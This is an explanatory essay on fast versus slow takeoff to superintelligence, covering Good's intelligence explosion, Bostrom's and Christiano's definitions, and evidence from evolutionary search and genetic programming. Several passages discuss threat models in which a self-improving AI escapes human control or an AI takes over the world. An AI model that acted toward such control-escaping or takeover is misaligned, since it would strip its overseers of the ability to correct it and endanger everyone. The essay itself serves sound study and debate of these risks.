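# Fast versus slow takeoff to superintelligence: the arguments from recursive self-improvement and the speed of evolutionary search

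## What takeoff means and how the question arose

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Writers' estimates of how long this would take range from minutes to centuries. The speed matters because governments can respond to a change that unfolds over decades but can do very little about one that is over in a day.

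Two arguments are often made for a fast takeoff. One is that computers can run an evolutionary search far faster than nature did, finding designs by repeated variation, testing and selection. The other concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the work of producing more capable AI, which then does that work better.

### Good's argument

The feedback argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is mostly about memory, meaning and the brain, but people remember it for the three-sentence passage that makes this argument.

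Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit this condition, but an excerpt on the e-book service Bookmate includes it.

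This is a reason to expect a chain of better and better machines, but not to expect the chain to be quick or even to go very far. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, and the percentage gain then halves each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The chain never ends, yet no machine is more than about 21% better than the first. Now suppose instead that each successor is twice as good as the last and takes half as long to build, starting from one year. The infinite series of doublings then fits into two years. Good's premises allow both cases, so "unquestionably" is too strong. He gave no figures for the size of each gain or the time each round takes, and he declined to speculate on the design of the later machines ("who am I to guess what principles they will devise?").

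He thought it "more probable than not" that the first machine would arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which is evidence that he underestimated the difficulty of building one. It doesn't affect his conditional argument about what would follow if one were built.

Good's machine far surpasses every human from the start, so it is already a superintelligence, and his explosion begins where a takeoff ends. Later writers started the feedback loop earlier. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom started it when AI reaches human level and AIs help to build better AIs. He added that human-level AI would attract more funding, that faster processors alone would make it think faster, and that one AI could copy skills directly from another. From this he concluded that superintelligence would follow before long, though he gave no specific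 timescale.

### Three questions under one word

Older texts use the terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff where newer ones use "fast" and "slow", and neither pair has a settled meaning. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen competing definitions. Most of the confusion comes from merging three questions: how long the transition to superintelligence takes, whether progress jumps above its earlier trend, and whether one project gets far ahead of all the others.

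The length of a takeoff is the time it takes, whereas its discontinuity depends on the trend that came before. Katja Grace, a researcher who collected arguments on the point, measures the size of a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. If a score had been rising by 5 points a year and one new system added 50, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. A capability that had always doubled every month would show no discontinuity, but it would still grow too fast for anyone who planned by the year. The measure also depends on which past period is extrapolated. For example, a forecaster who extrapolated the growth of the 1700s would have missed the industrial revolution.

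Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, disagreed on the last of the three questions. Yudkowsky expected a single self-improving system to outgrow the world's ability to control it, while Hanson expected projects to stay roughly level in capability. Hanson has also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double on a timescale of months, which is fast by any ordinary standard, although people often describe his view as "slow takeoff".

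Any of these answers can go with almost any other. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks that a small group or an AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she finds that less likely. The mechanism doesn't determine the speed either. AISafety.info, an introductory reference on AI risk, reports that Yudkowsky came to think ordinary improvement by human researchers might produce big enough leaps before self-improvement mattered. It also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known defender of slow takeoff, considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". Here, an intelligence explosion means recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up, even if it starts gradually.

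### Bostrom's time scales

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He measured from roughly human-level AI to what he called strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly greater than the combined intellect of present-day humanity. That is a much higher threshold than outperforming the best individual humans. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one.

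Other glossaries divide the scale differently. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, a takeoff that lasts months counts as "hard", so a six-month takeoff is hard by that definition but moderate by the one in Bostrom's book.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows when to say a takeoff has begun. AI already does some things better than people and others worse, and there may never be a day on which it becomes "human-level". *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that such AI arrives by 2100, it gives about a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 50% chance of one shorter than three years. If takeoff is measured by the same shares of AI research and development instead, the chances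 fall to about 10% and 30%, although the underlying forecast is the same. In that forecast, automation reaches AI research before it reaches the wider economy, so a takeoff measured by research tasks starts earlier.

### Christiano's output-doubling test

In 2018, Christiano proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff in this sense. He chose this test because he thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether weaker systems will have transformed the economy before powerful AI arrives.

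Kokotajlo, working with the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently with no earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. Figures for those millennia are sparse, and the older case is less certain. Still, a "fast" transition in this proportional sense may have a precedent, though on a timescale of millennia.

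A "slow" takeoff need not take many years, as an example with illustrative figures shows. Suppose AI can substitute for human workers in everything, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 1 and triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
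| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 106 | 5% |
| 2 | 106 | 9 | 115 | 9% |
| 3 | 109 | 27 | 136 | 18% |
| 4 | 113 | 81 | 194 | 42% |
| 5 | 116 | 243 | 359 | 85% |
| 6 | 119 | 729 | 848 | 136% |

World output more than triples between year 1 and year 5, and does not double within a single calendar year until year 6. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. But AI produces only a quarter as much as people do in year 3, and six times as much as they do in year 6. If AI is roughly human-level in year 4 and superintelligent in year 6, the takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

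The takeoff in this model also only just counts as slow. If the intervals may start on any day of the year, the four-year doubling ends only about two months before the one-year doubling begins. If AI output quadrupled each year instead of tripling, the takeoff would count as fast. The model comes from a comment, evidently by Christiano, under the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, which puts the dividing line at about a threefold yearly increase. The commenter had once given fast takeoff a 30% chance and now said 40 to 50%, with nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the line. He also gave a reason to expect a slower takeoff than the model implies, which is that people and AI will probably make each other more productive, so output would rise earlier than it does when their separate outputs are simply added.

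Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to the test. In the future he considers most likely, growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies, so output statistics would show no sign of takeoff until it was over. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, but thought the wording missed his point. His objection seems fair, because the test measures how much weaker AI changes the economy beforehand and is a poor guide to how much time anyone has. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for dropping the word "slow" altogether because people hear it as a claim that superintelligence is far off. It suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

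### Why evolution and self-improvement bear on speed

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate designs, which may be circuits, programs or the settings of a neural network. A test called a fitness function scores each one. The search discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes or combines parts of several, and scores the new population. It repeats this for as many rounds as computing time allows. Nobody has to understand why a winning design works. Some people have thought this process bears on takeoff because a blind search of this general kind produced human intelligence, and a computer can run the rounds much faster. If scoring a candidate takes one second, a machine that tests one candidate per round completes more than 600 million rounds in the twenty years or so of a human generation. On this view, work that took nature hundreds of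 millions of years might take a computer very little time. But the inference also requires each round to achieve about as much as one of nature's.

In a self-improvement loop, AI systems do some of the research that produces the next AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* starts from a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of that work. Later systems do 5% or 50%, and one that can do anything a person can do could do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. An example in *Superintelligence 6* shows why the share matters. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which nobody would notice. If its products did nearly all the staff's work, the same 10% would speed up the next round by almost 10%. Bostrom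 uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. He writes the rate of improvement as "optimization power", the effort going in, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of getting a further gain out of that effort. After crossover, a loop that supplies more effort every round speeds up only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the effort.

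### Chronology

The terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" come from mailing lists. Between about 1998 and 2002, members of the Extropians list, a forum for technological optimists, and of SL4, a smaller list that Yudkowsky started, argued over programs that could rewrite themselves. By April 2002 both terms were familiar enough to need no explanation. *singularity logic loop* (Yudkowsky, 2002) replies to an Extropian who described the hardest takeoff he knew of, in which an AI writes all the remaining software without human guidance in the last few minutes.

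In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world, and they later debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky set out his side at length in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Bostrom's book brought the subject to general readers in 2014.

Grace's article and Christiano's post on takeoff speeds are both dated 24 February 2018. Christiano's post made him Hanson's successor as the leading gradualist, though he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He and Yudkowsky met on a Discord server on 14 September 2021 to work through their differences. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano as expecting investment and capability to rise continuously,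 and Yudkowsky as expecting a phase change.

The argument became more quantitative in 2025 and 2026. Economists modelled the conditions under which automated research would become self-reinforcing, and AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify how much AI is accelerating AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They add that the companies are best placed to track this but may be reluctant to share what they find because competitors are watching.

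## How fast evolution searches, and what a faster search would show

### Vinge's argument

The best-known argument from speed comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He compares three ways of finding out whether a design works. Natural selection tries each design in the real world, so organisms with bad designs die and every result takes at least a generation. People can imagine the results of an action, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection. Vinge argues that machines running such imagined trials much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. Developments expected to take a million years might then arrive within a century, and the change might come "in the blink of an eye".

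In this comparison, the step from natural selection to people brought a better method of search, while the step from people to machines, as Vinge describes it, mostly runs the same method faster. People overtook natural selection because they could reject a bad idea without building it. Faster breeding doesn't explain it, since human generations are longer than those of most animals. Vinge recognized the difference between speed and method himself. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that merely runs faster, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

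Speed alone would still matter a great deal. At a million times human speed, Vinge's figure in one example, a mind would do a year of human thought in 32 seconds. But the speed of a finished mind is little guide to how long it would take to find its design. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies" for what would follow within a month or a day of the first such machine.

The design itself might come from an evolutionary search on fast computers. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) lists this among the common proposals for building AI. The speed of the search would depend on how much each generation of selection achieves and how much computing each generation takes.

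### The limit in bits per generation

Biologists and physicists have measured selection in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. Suppose two parents have 16 offspring and only 2 survive to breed. Selection has kept one in eight, which is at most log₂(8) = 3 bits. With 4 offspring and 2 survivors, it is at most 1 bit. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, uses the 16-offspring example and estimates roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals. Many mammals have more than four young, but luck partly determines which of them die.

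This would make evolution slow. Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a useful gene variant. The variant's share of the population has to double ten times before every animal has it, which takes 10 bits. At 1 bit per generation, that means at least ten generations, even if every death falls on an animal without the variant. If twenty equally rare variants had to share that 1 bit per generation, spreading them all would take at least 200 generations.

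Robert Worden published a derivation of this limit in 1995 and restated it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If each pair has N offspring on average, a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. He counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. For example, if half the animals in a species have blue eyes and half have brown, the species gains one bit by the time they all have blue eyes. The limit covers the whole animal, including the immune system, and Worden expects the brain's share to be less than 1 bit per generation. Waiting for a useful mutation to occur slows evolution further.

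About 250,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. At 1 bit per generation, selection could have added only 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes.

### What recombination adds

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different figure for species that reproduce sexually. In *Why have sex?* (MacKay, 2002), a draft chapter of his textbook, he models a genome as a string of G bits, each either good or bad. An animal's fitness is its number of good bits. Each couple has four children, each child inherits every bit at random from one parent or the other, and the fitter half of all the children survive.

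Suppose G is 10,000 and the bits start out random. The children then average 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good bits. By MacKay's measure, each extra good bit is worth about two bits of information, so the population gains about 80 bits in one generation, even though only half the children died. The standard deviation grows with the square root of G, and so does the gain. A genome with 100 million positions could gain on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

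Without sex, a population in the same model gains only about 1 bit per generation. Useful mutations that arise in two different families can't come together in one descendant, so the families compete and one of the mutations is lost. With recombination, selection can remove one bad gene in one family and a different one in another, and later generations inherit both improvements. For a genome of 1,000 bits, MacKay's equations predict that a sexual population goes from random to perfect in about 80 generations, compared with between 1,000 and 2,000 for mutation alone.

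Yudkowsky found the same effect by accident. He had argued that removing each harmful mutation requires one death, so selection could protect at most about 100 million meaningful DNA bases from copying errors. At two bits per base, that would limit the design information in a human being to 25 megabytes. He then checked the argument with a simulation that included sexual reproduction, and the results did not match it. Another participant, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. MacKay's model predicts this relationship for sexual species and a simple inverse for asexual ones. At one error per 100 million bases, the simple inverse gives Yudkowsky's limit of 100 million bases, while the inverse square gives a limit far larger than the human genome. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure.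 He kept the limit of about 1 bit per generation, mainly because species don't seem to gain thousands of bits at a time.

Worden rejects MacKay's model because it adds up the contributions of separate genes, whereas the parts of a living thing depend on one another. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell, for example, fails if any one enzyme fails, so fitness is closer to a product than to a sum. This objection is partly right, but if every factor is above zero, ranking animals by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. Selection that keeps the top half would then work much as it does in MacKay's model. The objection is stronger where one missing part makes all the others useless, as Worden thinks is true of eyes and brains.

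Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. The information a population gains in one generation can't exceed k × N × C, where N is the population size and C measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 where selection acts on both parents. This allows up to N times as much as the early limits did, but a population comes near it only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection makes a gene spread faster, and much of the variation in fitness goes into that extra speed instead of changing which genes eventually prevail. Earlier derivations, including Worden's, reached the stricter limit because they left chance out of the model.

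With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the new limit is 600 bits per generation, so one bit per generation is not a general law. At 600 bits per generation, a million generations would add up to a tenth of what the human genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains. Real species may often have gained information at about one bit per generation.

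The result also applies to evolution inside a computer. A programmer can use recombination and choose as large a population as the budget allows, and the maximum gain per generation rises in proportion to the population size, N. But the computer has to score every candidate, so doubling the population also doubles the scoring work. Harsher selection doesn't solve this, because although it speeds up the early gains, beyond a certain point it removes the variety that later gains depend on.

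### The cost of running evolution again

At one generation per second, a computer would get through 250,000 generations in about three days. That sounds like an argument for a very fast takeoff, but it leaves out what has to happen within each second. Suppose that the only way to tell whether one candidate mind is better than another is to let each live a whole simulated life. Take a brain to need 10¹⁵ operations per second, a life to last 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) and the population to be 10,000. These are illustrative figures, and they give:

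10¹⁵ × 10⁹ × 10,000 × 250,000 = 2.5 × 10³³ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a large language model from 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The evolutionary search would take about five million times as many. To finish in three days, a computer would have to do the equivalent of twenty Grok 4 training runs every second. A machine performing 10²¹ operations per second would need about 79,000 years.

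All four factors count equally in the total, but the length of the test is the one that designers could change most.

| Test for each candidate | Operations for the whole search | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ seconds (32 years) | 2.5 × 10³³ | 5 million times as many |
| 10⁵ seconds (about a day) | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 500 times as many |
| 1 second | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | one two-hundredth as many |

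The search would already take little compute if one second of simulated life were enough to show which mind was better. A test that short can measure reflexes or the ability to solve a small puzzle, but it's hard to see how it could measure the ability to plan for a year or carry out a research project. Selection improves only what the test measures. The number of generations needed is also uncertain, since a well-designed search might need far fewer than nature did, or more if nature's success depended on luck.

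The calculation also leaves out the computing needed to produce its starting point, something as capable as the common ancestor of people and chimpanzees, which nobody has in software. It counts only the computing for brains, not for the world around them. Simulating weather, predators and other animals' bodies could take more computing than the brains do, although an AI might be able to evolve in simple games that need very little.

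Published estimates that go back to the first nervous systems are much higher. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), concluded that computers would need more than another century of Moore's law to match the computing done over the whole evolution of intelligence. Moore's law is the long-running trend of the number of components on a chip doubling about every two years. A century of doubling at that pace would increase computing power about 10¹⁵-fold.

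Ajeya Cotra included a similar estimate in a 2020 report that forecast when AI would transform the world. She used several quantities from biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train such an AI. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the assumption that training takes as much computing as all evolution since the first neurons, according to Epoch AI. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations per second, for all the nervous systems alive at a given moment, and got 10⁴¹ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt explain in their 2023 review of criticisms of the anchor that it covers all animals with neurons. The illustrative total above covers just one population of apes, which is why Cotra's total is 40 million times as large. She gave this anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast and regarded it as an upper bound.

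Her lifetime anchor counts only the computing that one human brain does as it matures. With the brain speed and lifespan used above, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. The evolution anchor is about 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor, so present-day training is near the low end of the range between them. Gradient descent, which trains a network by working out from each error how to adjust every connection, has evidently achieved a good deal with far less computing than evolution used. The evolution anchor is therefore a poor estimate of how much computing AI will need, and at most shows how much would be enough.

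### The observer selection effect

Even that weaker claim depends on evolution having been a reasonably reliable way to produce intelligence. The usual argument is that engineers who know what they are looking for should be able to match what a blind process did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our evidence for evolution's reliability is biased, because anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was.

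Suppose that intelligent life arises on one Earth-like planet in ten. Now suppose instead that it arises on only one in 10¹⁸, in a universe with enough planets for it to happen somewhere. Observers in both universes would find that evolution had produced them, so they couldn't infer from that fact alone which universe they were in. In the second universe, a faithful rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligent life. A programmer simulating evolution there would need about 10¹⁸ reruns on average, which would raise the computation required from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁵⁹.

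Other evidence from Earth's history can help, provided that observers would not have been bound to find it. Humans had to have intelligent ancestors, but they could have evolved on a planet without intelligent octopuses. In a set of slides, Shulman argues that octopuses, crows and elephants separately evolved considerable intelligence from a common ancestor something like a flatworm. This suggests that evolving such an animal from a simple nervous system is fairly easy.

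It leaves open whether the other steps toward human intelligence were easy too. Shulman gives two other possibilities. The last step, from a chimpanzee's or a crow's level to a human one, may have been very unlikely. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may have had an unusually good nervous system design that was easy to extend. All these animals inherited that design, so they don't count as fully independent successes, and such an ancestor could be rarer than it appears because of the selection effect.

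Shulman and Bostrom also examine the timing of evolution and several rival rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists. Under some of these rules, one's existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist, which largely cancels the selection effect. Philosophers haven't agreed on which rule is right. The animal evidence seems the more useful part of the reply because it holds under more of the rules, but it doesn't extend to human intelligence.

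### From a fast search to a fast takeoff

A cheaper or faster search would bring AI forward, other things being equal. If the search needs five million times as much computing as Grok 4 did, and the amount developers can afford doubles every year, they can afford it after about 22 years. A method that needed a thousand times less computing would save ten of those years. This calculation covers only when AI might arrive, not how quickly superintelligence would follow.

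Suppose developers start the search as soon as they have a machine that can reach human-level AI in five years. If getting from there to superintelligence takes the same number of operations, the machine needs another five years. This would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and the system would have improved at a similar rate before and after it reached human level. A machine a thousand times faster would get from human level to superintelligence in under two days. But unless something had stopped them, developers would have started the search on slower machines long before they had one that fast.

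One such obstacle would be that nobody knew how to write the software. Computers would keep improving, so by the time someone worked out how, there would be far more computing power than the software needed. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Vinge described the idea without using the term. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that machines with minds would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If a human-level program needs 10¹⁵ operations per second and its developer already has a machine that performs 10²¹, the developer can run a million copies on the first day. If the program needs the whole machine, the developer can run only one copy until more hardware is available.

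An evolutionary search that takes a lot of computation also leaves an overhang. A machine that performs 2.5 × 10³³ operations in five years does about 1.6 × 10²⁵ per second. Once the search is over, it could run 16 billion human-level minds at human speed, roughly twice the number of people alive. This would produce a sudden change only if the minds found earlier in the search were of little use or nobody used them. The machine could have stopped a year earlier and run 16 billion slightly less capable minds. If those were already useful, their developer would have had good reason to put them to work, and the world would have felt the effects before human-level AI arrived.

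The minds just short of the goal would be of little use if the search had to cross a threshold, where a small change in the design makes a very large difference to what it can do. Worden and MacKay disagree about how genes combine, which bears directly on this. Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design information before it increases the number of offspring by 20%. If those bits are 40 yes-or-no choices, and each correct choice helps a little on its own, as in MacKay's model, selection can settle all of them in about 40 generations even at 1 bit per generation, and the score rises throughout.

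If nothing helps until all 40 choices are right, a random candidate has about one chance in a trillion of getting them all right. A computer that tested 10,000 candidates per second would need about three and a half years on average to find one that did. The score would stay flat until then and jump when it was found.

This weakens the case that evolutionary search alone would produce a fast takeoff. When small changes each help on their own, the search is quick but progress is smooth. When many parts have to be right together, progress can be sudden, but the search takes far longer to get there, with the time growing exponentially in the number of parts. A sudden takeoff would need a threshold low enough for the search to cross but high enough to make a large difference. Human intelligence may have depended on such a threshold. For software, some of the evidence comes from programs that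 people have evolved.

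## Genetic programming and programs that evolve better ways to evolve

Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which the candidates are computer programs. Turing suggested "genetical or evolutionary search" as a route to machine intelligence in 1948, and several researchers evolved small programs in the 1980s, according to *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010). John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, turned the idea into a general method and published a book about it in 1992.

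### Koza's algorithm

Koza represents a program as a tree. Each leaf holds an input or a constant, and each branching point holds a function that acts on the values returned by the branches below it. For example, the formula (x + 1) × x has × at the top, with x + 1 on one branch and x on the other. Trees are useful because any branch can replace any other and the program will still run. Swapping random stretches of text between two ordinary programs would nearly always produce something the computer rejects.

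The user chooses the inputs, the functions, the fitness function, the population size and the score at which to stop. The computer generates a population of random trees, then repeatedly scores them and picks parents at random, with better odds for higher scorers. Crossover swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another, mutation replaces a random branch with a newly grown one, and some parents pass into the next generation unchanged.

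Crossover typically produces about 90% of the new population and mutation about 1%. The tutorial *Genetic Programming* (2011) explains that some versions of genetic programming can also change a program's architecture, such as its number of subroutines.

*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, on the website of Koza's company, works through an example with a population of only four. The goal is a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. A formula's error is the area between its curve and the target curve.

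| Random program | Simplifies to | Error | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 0.67 | Passes through unchanged, and also becomes a parent |
| (x × x) + 1 | x² + 1 | 1.00 | Becomes a parent |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 1.70 | Mutates |
| x | x | 2.67 | Leaves no offspring |

(The company printed 1.67 for the third error, a small slip.) The mutation replaces the 2 with x ÷ x, which equals 1, and the error falls to 1.00. Crossover then replaces the first x in the second program with the branch x + 1 from the first program. This gives (x + 1) × x + 1, which equals x² + x + 1, and the run ends with an error of zero after one generation.

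The example is contrived, but the crossover is less lucky than it looks. The computer could cut each parent at any of five points, so there are 25 possible swaps, and seven of them produce a perfect formula. Most of the luck was in starting with a population that already contained both pieces needed for the answer.

### Inventions and faster computers

By 2010 Koza had counted 76 results that he called "human-competitive". A result qualifies if it meets any of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention, being publishable as new science or holding its own in a contest with people. The standard is generous enough to include an electrical filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917 and a program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at a robot soccer competition. The list also includes two new designs for controllers, the devices that keep a machine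 at a set speed or temperature, which received a United States patent in 2005.

Koza argued that results had improved as computers got faster. His group used five machines between 1987 and 2002, and then ran the last one for about nine times as long as usual.

| Period | Computing, relative to the first machine | Most advanced kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 1 | Toy problems |
| 1994–1997 | 9 | Two human-competitive results unrelated to patents |
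| 1995–2000 | 204 | Inventions patented in the twentieth century |
| 1999–2001 | 1,481 | Circuits including their physical layout |
| 2000–2002 | 13,900 | Six inventions patented in 2000 or later |
| 2002 (29-day runs) | about 130,000 | Two patentable new inventions |

If this is a fair summary, each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly one step up in quality. Koza assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, so a step would take about five years. Such progress is steady and doesn't speed up by itself. The table is weak evidence even for steady progress, because Koza decided what counted as a step, and his group was also improving its methods and choosing new problems. The number of human-competitive results also didn't rise smoothly across the five machines, which produced 0, 2, 12, 2 and 12.

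He predicted more frequent and more impressive results as computers improved. Computers did improve, but the large advances in AI after 2010 came mainly from neural networks trained by gradient descent.

Evolutionary search has produced designs that no engineer would have drawn. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip. He scored each candidate on how well it distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The winning circuit did this with fewer than 100 of the chip's cells and without a clock, which digital circuits normally need to keep time. Some of the cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them, evidently because it relied on physical side effects in the silicon. It also worked less well on a different part of the same chip. Thompson had tested his candidates in only one place,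 so selection did not favour designs that worked elsewhere.

### Stepping stones in Avida

The last section left open whether evolving software faces thresholds, where no change helps until many parts are right together. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, a software world of small programs that copy themselves. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which mutated through occasional copying errors. Programs that performed logic functions received extra processing time, so they reproduced faster.

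The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, and EQU needs at least five NANDs combined with other instructions. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing speed by 32, while eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

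EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers then ran 50 more in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. Programs in the second set tended to stay short and reproduce quickly, so those populations tried more genetic variants, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million in the first set. They still failed because simpler functions, which could have served as intermediate steps, earned no reward.

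No particular intermediate function was necessary for EQU to evolve. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, a somewhat lower proportion than before.

In the population that the researchers traced most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the winning line of descent. A single mutation completed it, but the function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. Someone who tested only for EQU would have seen 110 failures followed by complete success, and would have missed a good deal of earlier progress on the other eight functions. Whether AI progress looks discontinuous may similarly depend on which abilities people measure.

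Lenski and colleagues answer the complaint that they stacked the deck by pointing out that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good reply for biology, but the requirement is a problem for anyone who wants to evolve an AI, because the programmer has to provide those stages and needs some idea of the route to AI to do so.

### Why runs stall

Runs of genetic programming often improve quickly and then stop improving. One reason is bloat, in which programs grow longer without working any better. Most changes to working code do harm, but changes to code that does nothing are harmless, so the offspring of a program padded with such code are more likely to score as well as it did. Padding therefore spreads, and every test takes longer. DEAP's *Symbolic Regression Problem*, a tutorial for a programming library, follows Koza's suggestion of limiting program trees to a depth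 of 17, although a tree of that depth can still hold more than 100,000 functions and inputs.

Simply penalizing length can do harm too. Overcoming Bias' *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?* describes model circuits where innovation is easy with sixteen logic gates but not with four. Spare gates let a circuit change in ways that make no difference at first and prove useful later. A penalty on size might remove the spare gates and leave the search stuck. In Avida, too, programs usually grew longer before EQU appeared.

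A fitness function can also be deceptive, rewarding changes that lead away from the goal. If a robot in a maze is scored by its straight-line distance from the exit, selection will favour robots that run into a dead end next to the exit over robots that have started on the longer route that reaches it. In the Avida population described above, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that version of the genome. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed this route.

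Harsh selection makes deception worse because it removes variety. Suppose the computer chooses each parent by drawing ten programs at random from a population of 1,000 and taking the best. Without mutation, descendants of the best program make up about 1% of the population after one generation, 10% after two, 63% after three and practically all of it after four, which leaves crossover with nothing new to combine. One remedy is to keep changing the test. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes later work with Avida in which programs evolved alongside parasites, so a defence that had worked could stop working.

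Testing also requires a lot of computation. Koza notes that in most of his 76 cases, simulating the circuits, lenses or other designs took most of the computing time, and the evolutionary algorithm itself took much less. The run that produced the two new controllers used 1,000 processors for four weeks.

### How the encoding shapes variation

These problems all depend on what a random change does to a program, which depends on how the program is represented. Evolvability is how readily variation in a system produces improvements that selection can keep. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, compared what biologists and programmers had learned about evolvability.

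Wagner and Altenberg's main example from computing is Richard Friedberg's 1959 attempt to evolve programs by mutating their code. It failed because nearly every mutation scrambled the program's behaviour, so good programs had no better offspring than bad ones. Koza later succeeded by recombining branches of program trees. Both men relied on random variation and selection, and Wagner and Altenberg attribute the difference in results to the encoding and the way the genetic operators act on it.

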